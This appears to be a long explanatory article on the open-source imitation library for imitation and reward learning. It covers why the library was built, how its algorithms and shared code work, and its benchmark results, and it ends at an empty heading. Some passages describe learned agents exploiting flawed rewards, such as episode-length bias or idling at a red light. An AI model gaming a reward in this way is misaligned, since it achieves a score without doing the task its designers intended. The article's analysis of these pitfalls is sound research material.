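# The imitation library: open-source reward learning and imitation learning from CHAI and FAR AI

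## What is the imitation library, and why was it built?

*imitation* is an open-source Python library for training artificial agents from human data. Some of its seven algorithms copy the behaviour of an expert, and others estimate what the expert, or a person judging the agent, wants. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, California, began it in 2018 under Adam Gleave, then a PhD student, and the nonprofit FAR AI later joined the work. The code is on the website GitHub, where anyone can propose a change (a "pull request"). A maintainer reviews each proposal and may merge it.

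The library belongs to a branch of AI called reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot. At each step it observes the current state and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, which in modern work is usually a neural network. A reward function scores each step, and the return is the sum of those scores over an episode, or one run from start to finish. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return. Most RL code connects to its environments through a standard programming interface, Gym, or its maintained successor, Gymnasium.

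The reward function defines the task. For chess it is easy to write, since a win can score +1. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) contrasted this with driving a car, where a good reward function is much harder to design but a good demonstration is often easy to get. A programmer would have to put numbers on progress, comfort, courtesy and the risk of a crash, and weigh them correctly against each other. Tasks that involve other people are harder still. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *DERAIL* that the designer cannot fully anticipate what users want, let alone write it down as a procedure.

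The alternative is to learn from people directly. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from an expert, who may be a person or an already trained agent. Imitation learning turns demonstrations into a policy. Reward learning uses human data to produce a reward function, which an ordinary RL algorithm can then use to train a policy. Reward learning from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it works backwards from behaviour to reward. Preference comparison instead learns the reward function from judgements about which of two clips of behaviour is better.

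In IRL, demonstrations never determine a single reward function. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, give the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy is then optimal, including the expert's, so this reward fits any set of demonstrations perfectly. Every practical IRL algorithm therefore has to add a further principle for choosing among the possible reward functions.

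The kind of data an algorithm learns from also matters. In one of Freire and colleagues' toy tasks, the expert starts at the root of a small tree of states, and the learner starts one branch down, in a part of the tree that the expert never enters. The algorithms that learned from demonstrations inevitably failed because the demonstrations held no information about the learner's part of the tree. Preference comparison succeeded because it used judgements about the learner's own attempts.

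### Why alignment researchers wanted it

CHAI is a research group based at UC Berkeley, with affiliates at other universities. The computer scientist Stuart Russell directs the group, which started in 2016. Its stated goal is to reorient AI research towards "provably beneficial systems", so that machines more capable than people do not produce bad and perhaps irreversible outcomes.

FAR AI is a nonprofit that began in 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research, with Gleave among its leaders. Its original purpose was to supply engineers to AI safety researchers who had no team. It has since become a research organisation itself, and it secured over $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

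Reward learning is closely tied to CHAI's view of what is wrong with AI. In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) criticises the "standard model", in which designers give a machine a fixed objective and assume that they have stated it completely and correctly. His example is social media software that selects content to maximise "engagement", which he argues has pushed people towards extremes. In CHAI's proposed alternative, the machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer. The machine is explicitly uncertain what that future is and treats human behaviour as evidence about it. This approach requires algorithms that infer people's preferences from their behaviour.

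In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) define the best-known formal version of this idea, a game played by a human and a robot. The human's reward function determines the payoff of both, but the robot does not know that function at the start. They proved that a human who acts optimally as if alone is not playing the game well, because a good partner would also teach the robot.

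None of the seven algorithms in *imitation* solves this game. They are more conventional, and treat the person as a source of data, with no strategy for teaching. So the library is better understood as a set of tools for CHAI's research than as an implementation of its central theory. This fits CHAI's (2019) announcement, which described the library as a public release of the imitation learning algorithms its researchers commonly used. FAR AI had a similar need. Its founding post listed, among the first jobs for its engineers, a reliable set of baseline implementations of algorithms that learn from human feedback.

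### What the library was supposed to do

Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) describe the library in *imitation*. Their main aim was to provide reliable baselines, which are existing methods that researchers compare new ones against in experiments.

They also wanted one interface for all the algorithms, so that a user who has trained an agent with one can switch to another without learning a new program. This matters for research as well as convenience, because if two algorithms come from unrelated codebases, the environments, networks and underlying RL code will probably differ too, and nobody can tell which difference produced the result.

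The remaining aim was modular code from which researchers can build new algorithms. According to the *imitation* documentation, users can swap the reward network, the policy network, the RL algorithm or the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights) without editing the library. Much of this modularity depends on Stable Baselines3 (SB3), a separate library of RL algorithms written in PyTorch, a standard framework for neural networks. *imitation* uses SB3 for the RL and adds the parts that learn from people.

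### The weak-baseline argument

Without reliable baselines, researchers can mistake a worse method for a better one. Suppose a researcher wants to show that a new method, B, beats an older one, A. The paper on A leaves out some details, so the researcher writes a version of A that is slightly wrong, perhaps because it skips a step that rescales the inputs. A correct version would score 90, but this one scores 60. Method B scores 80, so the researcher reports a gain of 20 points for a method that is 10 points worse.

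This can happen without anyone cheating. The errors also don't cancel out across the literature, because a researcher has much more reason to keep working on B until it performs well than to do the same for A.

The argument depends on the empirical premise that small details change results by as much as the differences that papers report. Gleave and colleagues cited two studies to support it. Both are now old and used small simulated robots, but the studies were large and careful for their time.

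Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, studied two RL algorithms, TRPO and its successor PPO. Researchers generally credited PPO's better scores to its new rule for limiting how far each update can change the policy. Engstrom and colleagues noticed that the standard PPO code contained nine other tricks, such as rescaling the rewards and normalising the observations, which the PPO paper barely described or left out. They trained each algorithm with and without such tricks. The figures below are average rewards, with at least 80 agents trained for each figure.

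| Algorithm | Code-level tricks | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO | no | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO | yes | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO | no | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

On Hopper, PPO with its tricks leads TRPO without them by 470 points, which is roughly the comparison the field had been making. When TRPO also has the tricks, the lead shrinks to 47 points, well inside the margin of error. On Humanoid, TRPO leads when both have the tricks. On Walker2d, PPO keeps about half of its lead, so its new rule may help there.

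The Humanoid reversal calls for a little caution because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of tricks for TRPO but gave PPO the standard set. The general point doesn't depend on that result, since on all three tasks the largest effect of adding the tricks was bigger than the largest effect of changing the algorithm.

Orsini and colleagues, at Google, asked a similar question about adversarial imitation learning rather than ordinary RL. In this family of methods, one network learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's while the agent learns to fool it. They wrote a single program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks with those choices set at random. Whether and how the program normalised its observations often mattered much more than the choice of reward formula or RL algorithm, which papers in this area usually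 focus on. There was no safe default, because normalisation helped a lot on some tasks and hurt on others.

Orsini and colleagues also found that a published conclusion had depended on its settings. An earlier study, using a single configuration, had found that good performance required the gradient penalty, a technique for restraining the discriminating network. Orsini and colleagues got excellent results without any such restraint on four of that study's five tasks, and left out the fifth as too simple.

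Their most uncomfortable result for *imitation* is that the ranking of design choices changed when the demonstrations came from people instead of trained agents. Only two tasks had usable human data, so this is suggestive at best. Still, it means that a baseline carefully checked against artificial experts may be a poor one for human demonstrations, even though the purpose of the work was to learn from humans.

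The library's own developers had run into the problem themselves. Freire and colleagues, three of whom later co-wrote the *imitation* paper, tested GAIL, a well-known adversarial method, as implemented in *imitation*, the older Stable Baselines, and code by the researcher Justin Fu. They used two tiny tasks with a variable horizon, meaning that an episode can end early and its length carries information about the task. One task gives the agent a point for every step, so it should keep going, while the other takes a point away for every step, so it should stop.

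The versions from *imitation* and Stable Baselines matched the expert when the goal was to continue the episode, and did worse than random when the goal was to end it. Fu's version did the reverse. Each had a built-in bias towards long or short episodes and matched the expert when that bias suited the goal, without having learned the task. A researcher who used only one of these tasks could have concluded that GAIL is excellent or that it is useless, depending on which implementation they used.

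To compare imitation methods fairly, Arulkumaran and Lillrank put seven algorithms into one codebase and gave each the same tuning budget. Behavioural cloning, the oldest and simplest, trains a network to predict the expert's action. It beat all six newer methods on two of the four simulated robots, came second to GMMIL on the third, and came last on the fourth. The newer methods other than GMMIL were hard to distinguish. Each result came from five runs that varied widely, so I would not read much into the exact ordering. Still, the comparison does not show the steady progress suggested by a series of papers that each report an improvement on the last.

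Later research has supported this premise. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran five popular implementations of PPO on 56 games. Three of them reached superhuman scores in half of their trials, and the other two in less than 15%. The team then repeated an earlier study with a different implementation of one RL algorithm, and two of the three outcomes they tested flipped. They also found 23 papers whose comparisons had assumed that different implementations of an algorithm are interchangeable.

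Some of the discrepancies they traced are very small. In SB3's version of DQN, another RL algorithm, the agent starts to reduce its random exploration immediately, while in Google's Dopamine library it starts much later. Since *imitation* takes its RL algorithms from SB3, it inherits SB3's choices too. Such choices remain in a shared library, but two research groups can use the same ones, and other people can inspect them. The drawback is that a bug in a popular baseline weakens every comparison that relies on it, so code quality matters more than it would for a single experiment.

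### How it compared with other codebases

Gleave and colleagues compared their library with six other codebases. *imitation* had seven algorithms, while the others had between one and four. The comparison also covered each codebase's software framework, which is PyTorch for *imitation*, and two signs of careful engineering.

*imitation* had 98% test coverage, meaning that automated tests ran 98% of its code at least once. The team estimated 49% to 89% for the other codebases where it could measure coverage. The maintainers now put *imitation*'s figure at "over 90%". The library also has static type checking, in which a tool looks for mismatches, such as text where a function needs a number, before the program runs.

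Gleave and colleagues chose these criteria themselves, and their library does well on them. High test coverage is good evidence that the developers took care over the code, but weaker evidence that an algorithm learns what it should, since a version of GAIL biased towards long episodes can run through every line without an error. Not all six codebases were really competitors, since Gleave and colleagues describe one of them, APReL, a library for learning rewards from preferences, as complementary to their own.

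The library's seven algorithms have also come to look like a limited selection. *Introducing CleanIL for Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which presents a newer library, describes *imitation* as the only well-maintained library the CleanIL developers could find in the area, but "very limited in variety". It says *imitation* lacks offline algorithms, which learn from a fixed dataset without acting in the environment, and model-based ones, which learn to predict how the environment will respond. The developers had a reason to stress these gaps because they were introducing their own library, and their criticism about offline methods is a bit too strong. Their own table lists behavioural cloning as offline, and *imitation* includes it, although it does lack model-based algorithms.

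## How do its algorithms work, and how do they share code?

The 2022 paper, *imitation*, covers seven algorithms, and the library later gained an eighth, soft Q imitation learning (SQIL). The algorithms differ in the data they need, whether they produce a policy or a reward function, and how much they rely on SB3's RL algorithms.

| Algorithm | Learns from | Main product | RL algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
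| Behavioural cloning | demonstrations | policy | none |
| DAgger | the expert's answers during training | policy | none |
| GAIL | demonstrations | policy | any in SB3 |
| SQIL | demonstrations | policy | SB3's DQN by default |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL | demonstrations and a full model of the environment | reward function | none |
| Density estimation | demonstrations | reward function | any in SB3 |
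| AIRL | demonstrations | reward function | SB3's PPO, A2C or SAC |
| Preference comparison | judgements between clips | reward function | any in SB3 |

### From demonstrations to a policy

For behavioural cloning, the library splits the demonstrations into pairs of a state s and the expert's action a. It then trains the policy π to minimise the average of −log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. The loss for a pair is 0.11 if this probability is 0.9, and 2.30 if it is 0.1. The version in *imitation* adds a small bonus for randomness in the policy and an optional penalty on large network weights.

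Cloning needs no RL and no contact with the environment, but the policy trains only on states the expert reached. Suppose a cloned driver drifts slightly towards the kerb. A careful expert was never that close, so the demonstrations don't show how to steer back, and the next action may make the drift worse. According to imitation's *Behavioral Cloning (BC)*, cloned policies often generalise poorly and don't recover well from errors.

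DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, fills this gap by asking the expert what to do in states that the learner reaches. Training runs in rounds. At each step the library executes the expert's action with probability β and the learner's action otherwise, but it always records the expert's action. By default β falls linearly from 1 in the first round to 0 in the sixteenth, so the learner gradually takes over from the expert. At the end of each round, behavioural cloning trains the policy on all the data collected so far. A comment in *imitation*'s source code describes DAgger as "just BC with some helpers".

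A drawback of DAgger is that it needs an expert throughout training. This is an odd task for a person, who must keep naming the right action while the learner's actions determine what happens next. The library's simpler DAgger trainer queries an already trained policy instead, though a lower-level version can take answers from a human.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) needs only the original demonstrations. Alongside the policy it trains a discriminator, whose output D is the estimated probability that a given step came from the expert. In the example in *imitation*'s documentation, the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. The user supplies 60 expert episodes, a learner that uses SB3's PPO, and an untrained network to serve as the discriminator. Training then repeats this loop:

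1. The learner acts in the environment. The library replaces the environment's own reward with −log(1 − D) at each step.
2. PPO updates the policy to increase the return from those rewards.
3. The library stores the learner's recent steps in a buffer.
4. It draws 1,024 steps from the demonstrations and 1,024 from the buffer, and labels the expert's steps 1 and the learner's steps 0.
5. The optimiser adjusts the discriminator to classify them better. The loss is −log D on an expert step and −log(1 − D) on a learner's step. The example repeats steps 4 and 5 eight times before the learner acts again.

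The learner's reward for each step equals the discriminator's loss on that step, so the reward is highest where the discriminator is most wrong. A step with D = 0.1 receives a reward of 0.11, and a step with D = 0.9 receives 2.30. The reward is never negative, which is consistent with the bias towards long episodes that Freire and colleagues found. The original GAIL paper used the opposite labels, with 1 for the learner, and a derivation in *imitation*'s source code converts the paper's formula to the library's convention.

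If the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the best possible discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. Every step then earns a reward of 0.69, so the reward no longer contains information about the task. GAIL therefore produces a policy but no useful reward function, although imitation's *Reward Networks* groups it with the IRL algorithms.

SQIL replaces the discriminator with fixed rewards of 1 for expert steps and 0 for the learner's own steps, and trains on them with an ordinary RL algorithm, DQN by default. DQN estimates a value Q(s,a) for each action in each state, which is the expected return after taking that action. It moves each estimate towards the reward for the step plus the slightly discounted value of the best action in the next state.

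These fixed rewards can teach the learner more than cloning does because an action's value also depends on the value of the next state. When the drifting car steers away from the kerb, that step gets a reward of 0, but it leads back to a state the expert visited, where the values are high, so the action gets a high value too. The learner can therefore discover how to recover without a demonstration.

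In *imitation*, SQIL is little more than a modified replay buffer, the store of past steps from which DQN trains. The buffer overwrites the reward of each new step with 0 and fills half of every training batch with expert steps. The developers acknowledge in the documentation that the name is a little misleading, because SB3's DQN does not use "soft" Q-learning. They also list SQIL as working only with discrete actions, such as "left" or "right", because it uses DQN by default. But the code accepts other SB3 algorithms that learn from stored steps, including some that handle continuous actions, so the limit seems to come from that default.

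### From demonstrations to a reward function

Maximum causal entropy (MCE) IRL is the most popular formulation of IRL, according to a tutorial by Gleave and Toyer (2022). To choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, it assumes that the expert usually picks better actions but sometimes picks worse ones:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a))

The sum runs over the actions available in the state. If there are two, with values 2 and 1, the expert picks the first with probability 0.73. Under a reward of zero everywhere, all actions have the same value and the model predicts random behaviour, so demonstrations from a purposeful expert are strong evidence against that reward. Different rewards can still lead to the same predictions. For example, adding 5 to the reward for every step changes no predictions if all episodes have the same length.

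The version in *imitation* works on environments small enough to list every state in a table. It starts with a guess at the reward and computes values backwards from the last step of the episode to get a policy. It then calculates how often that policy would visit each state, raising the reward for states the expert visits more often and lowering it for those the expert visits less often. It repeats these steps until the two sets of frequencies match. The method needs no trial and error because the user supplies the probability of every transition. This makes it a good reference for checking other algorithms on toy problems, but unsuitable for a robot with continuous joint angles.

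Density estimation is much cruder, and the 2022 paper presents it as a baseline. It centers a small bell curve on each demonstrated step and sums the curves to estimate how likely the expert is to be at any given point. According to imitation's *Density-Based Reward Modeling*, the user can estimate the density of single states, states with actions, or pairs of successive states. The reward is the logarithm of that density, and it stays fixed while an RL algorithm trains a policy on it.

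Frequent behaviour isn't always desirable. If an expert driver spends much of a trip waiting at red lights, the density is highest for a stationary car with its brake on, so an agent can get a high return by never leaving the first light.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) keeps GAIL's training loop but gives the discriminator a special form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Here f is the output of a network that takes the state and action as input, and π(a|s) is the probability of that action under the learner's current policy. The program can already compute the learner's behaviour, so the formula includes it directly and uses f to account for the expert's.

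To see why f works as a reward, suppose the expert and the learner visit a state equally often. The expert picks some action there with probability 0.6 and the learner with probability 0.2. Three quarters of the steps with that action then come from the expert, so the best discriminator outputs 0.75. The formula gives 0.75 only if exp(f) = 0.6, which is the expert's probability. When the learner's probability also reaches 0.6, D falls to 0.5 but f stays the same. GAIL's reward would be uninformative at that point, but f is still higher for the actions the expert favours.

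In general, then, f = log π(a|s) for the expert's policy. Under the MCE model that equals Q(s,a) − V(s), the value of the action relative to the value of the state. If each action has a fixed result, Q(s,a) is the reward r plus the discounted value of the next state s′, and so

f = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. So f is the expert's reward plus a difference between two state values. When the discounted f-values are added up over an episode, the state values cancel except at the two ends, and the choice of best policy doesn't change. The technical name for such an addition is potential shaping.

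The library's network for AIRL has a matching structure, with one part for the reward and another for the state values. After training, the code removes the state-value part and returns the reward part. According to imitation's *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, AIRL recovers a reward that generalises better than GAIL's when the environment's dynamics change. This makes sense, since state values depend on those dynamics and a good reward shouldn't. But the split isn't guaranteed. If the reward part also takes the action as an input, it can learn all of f and leave nothing for the state-value part.

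In the AIRL derivation, the learner should maximise f − log π(a|s), where the second term rewards randomness, but the AIRL code in *imitation* passes only f to the policy. Some RL algorithms add their own bonus for randomness, but the documentation's example uses PPO with that bonus set to zero. The learner then has an incentive to settle on one action in each state, even where the expert's actions vary, so f can be interpreted as the expert's reward only approximately.

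### From comparisons to a reward function

The remaining algorithm, deep RL from human preferences, is the library's version of preference comparison. A judge compares two segments of behaviour, 100 steps each by default. A network predicts a reward for every step, and the sum over a segment is its learned return, R. The Bradley–Terry model turns the two returns into the probability that the judge prefers the first segment:

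P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Suppose the learned returns of two segments are 3 and 1. The predicted probability that the judge prefers the first is P = 1/(1 + exp(−(3 − 1))) = 0.88. The loss is −log 0.88 = 0.13 if the judge prefers the first segment and −log 0.12 = 2.13 if the judge prefers the second. Training widens the gap between the returns in the first case and narrows it in the second. The gradient with respect to the gap is about seven times as large in the second case (0.88 versus 0.12), so the network learns most from judgements it predicted badly.

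Training alternates between the reward network and the agent's policy. The agent acts, the library cuts its behaviour into segments and collects judgements comparing pairs of them, the reward network trains on those judgements, and the agent then trains on the new reward. By default, the library collects a tenth of the judgements before the agent starts training. Otherwise, the agent might learn bad behaviour from an untrained reward network and never recover. The user can also train several reward networks at once and request judgements on the pairs where the networks disagree most.

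Despite the algorithm's name, the version that comes with the library doesn't use human judgements. According to imitation's *Preference Comparisons*, the only available source of judgements is synthetic and compares the segments by the environment's true reward. This is convenient for testing, because the right answer is known and no one has to supply it. But a researcher who wants to learn from people has to write the code that shows them clips and records their answers, and the library's own tests leave out the mistakes and inconsistencies of real judges.

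### How the algorithms share code

All eight algorithms inherit from a single class, `BaseImitationAlgorithm`. A class is a template for part of a program, and a subclass inherits everything in it except what the subclass replaces. This small base class handles logging and stops training if episodes differ in length, unless the user switches that check off. According to imitation's *Developer Guide*, a subclass called `DemonstrationAlgorithm` adds a standard way to load demonstrations and retrieve the trained policy. DAgger and preference comparison don't use this subclass because they collect their data during training. DAgger contains a complete behavioural cloning trainer, which it calls at the end of each round.

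GAIL and AIRL share much more code, because both are subclasses of `AdversarialTrainer`, which holds the training loop described above. According to the class's reference page in *imitation*, each needs to supply only the discriminator's output as the logit log(D/(1 − D)), the reward to use during training, and the reward to keep afterwards.

| | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator's logit | the network's output | f − log π(a\|s) |
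| Reward during training | −log(1 − D) | f |
| Reward kept afterwards | −log(1 − D) | f without the state values |

According to the 2022 paper, GAIL and AIRL "differ only in the choice of discriminator", a slight simplification because their rewards differ too. They share the code that samples batches and alternates between updating the discriminator and the policy, so differences in that code can't explain a gap in their scores.

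The code also keeps reward networks separate from policies. A reward network has one mode that produces a raw reward for training the network itself and another that produces a processed reward for training a policy. Users can choose to rescale the processed reward to a steady mean and variance, which often stabilises RL but would interfere with training the reward network.

A wrapper around the environment supplies the learned reward to SB3's algorithms. At each step, it replaces the environment's reward with the learned one and stores the original in the step's side information, as the reference page in *imitation* describes. SB3's algorithms need no modification because they can treat the wrapped environment like any other. GAIL, AIRL and preference comparison work this way, and SQIL gets the same effect through its buffer. A debugging option in the adversarial trainer leaves the true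 reward in place, so a user whose GAIL agent fails can check whether the RL part works.

In *imitation*, the user passes in the RL algorithm as an argument. In the older Stable Baselines library, GAIL is a subclass of one RL algorithm, TRPO (*Source code for stable_baselines.gail.model*), so anyone who wanted GAIL with a different RL algorithm had to rewrite it.

Switching from GAIL to AIRL in the documentation's pole-balancing example means replacing `GAIL` with `AIRL` and `BasicRewardNet` with `BasicShapedRewardNet`, the two-part network. The examples also use different settings, including 16 discriminator updates per round for AIRL and eight for GAIL, so users still have to tune the algorithms despite the shared interface.

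A new variant takes slightly more work. Suppose a researcher wants to know how GAIL behaves with the reward log D, which is never positive, in place of −log(1 − D), which is never negative. The new class is short:

```python
class LogDGAIL(GAIL):
    @property
    def reward_train(self):
        return LogDReward(self._reward_net)
```

The researcher also writes `LogDReward`, a small reward network that converts the discriminator's logit into log D. The demonstrations, discriminator training, learner and logging stay the same.

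### What the design costs

Because the library depends on SB3, a custom RL algorithm has to match SB3's interface, and the maintainers of *imitation* have to follow any changes to it. The claim that any SB3 algorithm will work also has exceptions. AIRL's formula uses the probability of each action, so the code accepts only two families of SB3 policy and raises an error for the rest, which excludes DQN and TD3. SQIL does not let users supply their own replay buffer. A developer wrote in a code comment that supporting this didn't seem worth the added complexity until someone had a concrete use for it.

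This design also makes the code harder to follow. In a single-file implementation of GAIL, a reader can trace the steps from the demonstrations to the policy update within a few screens. In *imitation*, the reward formula is in GAIL's file, the training loop is in the shared trainer, the network is in a third file, the environment wrapper is in a fourth, and PPO is in a different library. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off when they compare their library with APReL, and accept "greater implementation complexity" in return for scale and a broader range of algorithms.

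One function in the shared adversarial code takes an input named `labels_expert_is_one`, although its description gives the expert's label as 0. The mistake is only in the description and doesn't affect results, but a newcomer who wants to change the discriminator has to read several files to find out which is right.

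## How well do the implementations perform?

On standard tests with simulated robots, three of the library's algorithms (GAIL, behavioural cloning and DAgger) usually do about as well as the expert they learn from. AIRL is less reliable. The other four have no published results of this kind.

The evidence comes from two benchmarks. For the 2022 paper *imitation*, Gleave's team trained four algorithms on five robots: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker. They trained five agents for each combination of algorithm and robot, each from a different random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices), and tested every agent on about 50 episodes. The later *Benchmark Summary*, which came with version 1.0 of the library, covers the same four algorithms on newer versions of the five tasks, with ten runs for each combination.

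Returns differ greatly between tasks. In 2022 the expert earned 298 on Swimmer and 3,465 on HalfCheetah. Both benchmarks can be put on a common scale:

normalised score = (score − random) / (expert − random)

Scores are normalised so that random actions get 0 and the expert gets 1. For example, on Hopper in 2022, random actions had a return of −60, the expert 2,631 and DAgger 442, so DAgger's normalised score was (442 + 60) / (2,631 + 60) = 0.19. Each cell below gives the 2022 score and then the version 1.0 score.

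| | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.90 → 1.00 | 0.88 → 0.96 | 1.01 → 0.94 | 0.99 → 0.85 | 0.99 → 0.96 |
| AIRL | 0.09 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.63 | 1.02 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.28 → 0.46 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.99 → 0.92 | 0.86 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.94 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
| DAgger | 0.97 → 0.96 | 1.19 → 1.02 | 0.19 → 1.01 | 0.97 → 0.99 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
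| Expert's raw return | 2,408 → 2,540 | 3,465 → 1,670 | 2,631 → 204 | 298 → 296 | 2,673 → 2,500 |

The version 1.0 figures in the last row are approximate expert returns, which the *Benchmark Summary* does not list. They were calculated from the raw and normalised scores it gives for each algorithm. Two algorithms on the same task provide two equations, which can be solved for the expert and random returns.

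### The three failures of 2022

Seventeen of the twenty scores from 2022 are above 0.8. The exceptions are AIRL on Ant and Walker, and DAgger on Hopper.

Gleave's team pointed out that the original papers had not tested AIRL on Walker or DAgger on Hopper, so the methods themselves might be weak there. This explanation is less convincing for DAgger, which is cloning with extra answers from the expert. Cloning alone scored 0.86 on Hopper, so DAgger's 0.19 looks more like the result of a bad setting or a bug.

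AIRL's poor result on Ant needed a different explanation, because *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced AIRL, had reported success on a robot also called Ant. One version of AIRL returned 1,089 on that robot, against the expert's 1,538, and the overall difference between AIRL and GAIL was negligible. Gleave's team noted that the 2017 experiments used a custom Ant, whereas theirs used the standard one from Gym. They did not report a run on the custom Ant, which would have tested this explanation.

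Using PPO as the RL algorithm in the 2022 runs may also have hurt AIRL. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared AIRL trained with PPO and with SAC, another RL algorithm, on four robots including Walker. The SAC version learned faster and reached higher returns. Those experiments used older versions of the tasks, so they only suggest what may have gone wrong in *imitation*.

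The published margins of error for AIRL are also much too small. On HalfCheetah the 2022 table gives 3,444 ± 189. The five trained agents returned 1,674, 3,492, 3,652, 3,960 and 4,441, according to imitation's *Document running the entire benchmarking suite*. A 95% confidence interval from these five results is about ±1,300. The published figure matches a calculation that treats all 280 test episodes as independent, even though they came from only five agents. On Ant the interval should be about ±275 instead of ±37, but AIRL still clearly failed there, since its best agent returned 123 and the expert 2,408.

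In the same discussion, a contributor reran part of the benchmark and got 1,794 on Ant, compared with 1,953 for cloning in the paper. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.20), but the contributor had got a different result the day before and suggested rerunning everything.

### What changed in version 1.0

AIRL scored 0.98 on Ant in the later benchmark, with an expert about as good as the old one. This weakens the custom-Ant explanation, because the library's AIRL can evidently learn a version of Ant close to the standard one. The result doesn't establish the real cause, because the task version had changed and the training settings may have as well.

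AIRL did worse on HalfCheetah, with a mean of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.41 across ten runs. Over all 50 AIRL runs the mean was 0.79, but the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters, was 0.92. So most runs went well, and a minority of very bad ones pulled down the mean. Anyone who uses AIRL as a baseline should train several agents and report the results for all of them.

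DAgger's normalised score on Hopper rose from 0.19 to 1.01 even though its raw return fell from 442 to 205. The higher score mostly reflects a change of expert. CHAI publishes its trained experts under the name HumanCompatibleAI, and according to HumanCompatibleAI's *PPO Agent playing seals/Hopper-v1*, the expert for this task averages 203. CptAdolito69, in *PPO Agent playing seals/Hopper-v1*, reports a return of 3,333 on the same task after about 18 million training steps. A score near 1 on the newer Hopper therefore means that an algorithm has matched a very weak expert.

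The newer HalfCheetah expert is also weaker. Its return is 1,676 according to HumanCompatibleAI's *PPO Agent playing seals/HalfCheetah-v1*, about half the 2022 figure. On these two tasks, comparing raw returns across versions is meaningless, and comparing normalised scores is risky because the algorithms copied different behaviour. On Ant, Swimmer and Walker, the experts differ by less than 7%, so a rough comparison is reasonable.

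Even then, small differences between task versions can matter. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) tested four RL algorithms on two variants of Hopper and found that conclusions from one did not carry over to the other. A researcher who needs a baseline should run it on the exact task version used in the new experiment rather than copy a number from either table.

The version 1.0 page has two smaller problems. DAgger's scores seem to be scaled using a slightly lower expert return than the others. Its return of 2,303 on Ant is scored as 0.96, but would be 0.92 on the scale that fits the other three algorithms. Correcting this on all five tasks lowers DAgger's average from 0.995 to about 0.96, which is still the best of the four. The confidence intervals are also unreliable, since GAIL's interquartile mean of 0.957 falls outside its listed interval of 0.965 to 0.970.

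### Why the robots never stop early

Every episode in these benchmarks has a fixed length, even if the robot falls over. The developers fixed the length because variable-length episodes can make a useless algorithm look good.

CartPole, the pole-balancing task, normally ends an episode when the pole falls. Suppose a reward network has learned nothing from the expert and outputs 1 at every step. An agent that drops the pole after 20 steps gets a return of 20, and one that balances it for 500 steps gets 500, so ordinary RL will teach the agent to balance the pole. The method then scores well without having used the demonstrations. If the network outputs −1 instead, the agent learns to drop the pole as soon as possible.

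imitation's documentation describes this as learning "a single bit", the sign of the reward. GAIL's reward in the library is never negative, so it has the right sign for CartPole before any training. The maintainers cite an experiment by Kostrikov and colleagues in which GAIL reached a third of the expert's performance without seeing any demonstrations. Kostrikov's team also proposed a correction for the bias. The maintainers object that it only lets every algorithm exploit episode endings equally, because those endings still reveal information about the task.

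Their own solution is a companion package called seals, the Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications. *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) divides it into small diagnostic tasks and "renovated" versions of popular benchmarks. In the renovated Hopper, every episode runs for 1,000 steps even if the robot falls, so episode length carries no information. The renovated versions also remove scores from the agent's observations and add any information needed to compute the reward. For the robots this includes their position, because a network can't learn to reward forward movement without it.

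The renovation is incomplete for Atari games. Their episodes now have a constant length, but most of the games still show the score on screen. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists seals as an "early beta" whose code last changed in September 2023.

The library checks for episodes of different lengths when training with GAIL, AIRL and preference comparison. Behavioral cloning and DAgger are exempt because they learn from single steps and can't exploit episode length.

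If a task naturally ends early, the user can usually give it fixed-length episodes instead. For Hopper, setting `terminate_when_unhealthy=False` makes every episode run for 1,000 steps, according to Gymnasium's documentation. For a task that ends in success, the user can keep the agent in the final state until the time runs out. This slows training because the agent spends many steps in situations where its actions no longer matter.

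The user can also switch off the check with `allow_variable_horizon=True`, which the maintainers do not officially support. They accept it for studying the bias, for software tests, and for difficult tasks where the episode's ending provides little information about the task. For example, a robot may have to solve a Rubik's cube in an episode that ends when the robot falls over. In such cases, they want the researcher to disclose prominently that the ending provides some information.

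### The algorithms without a benchmark

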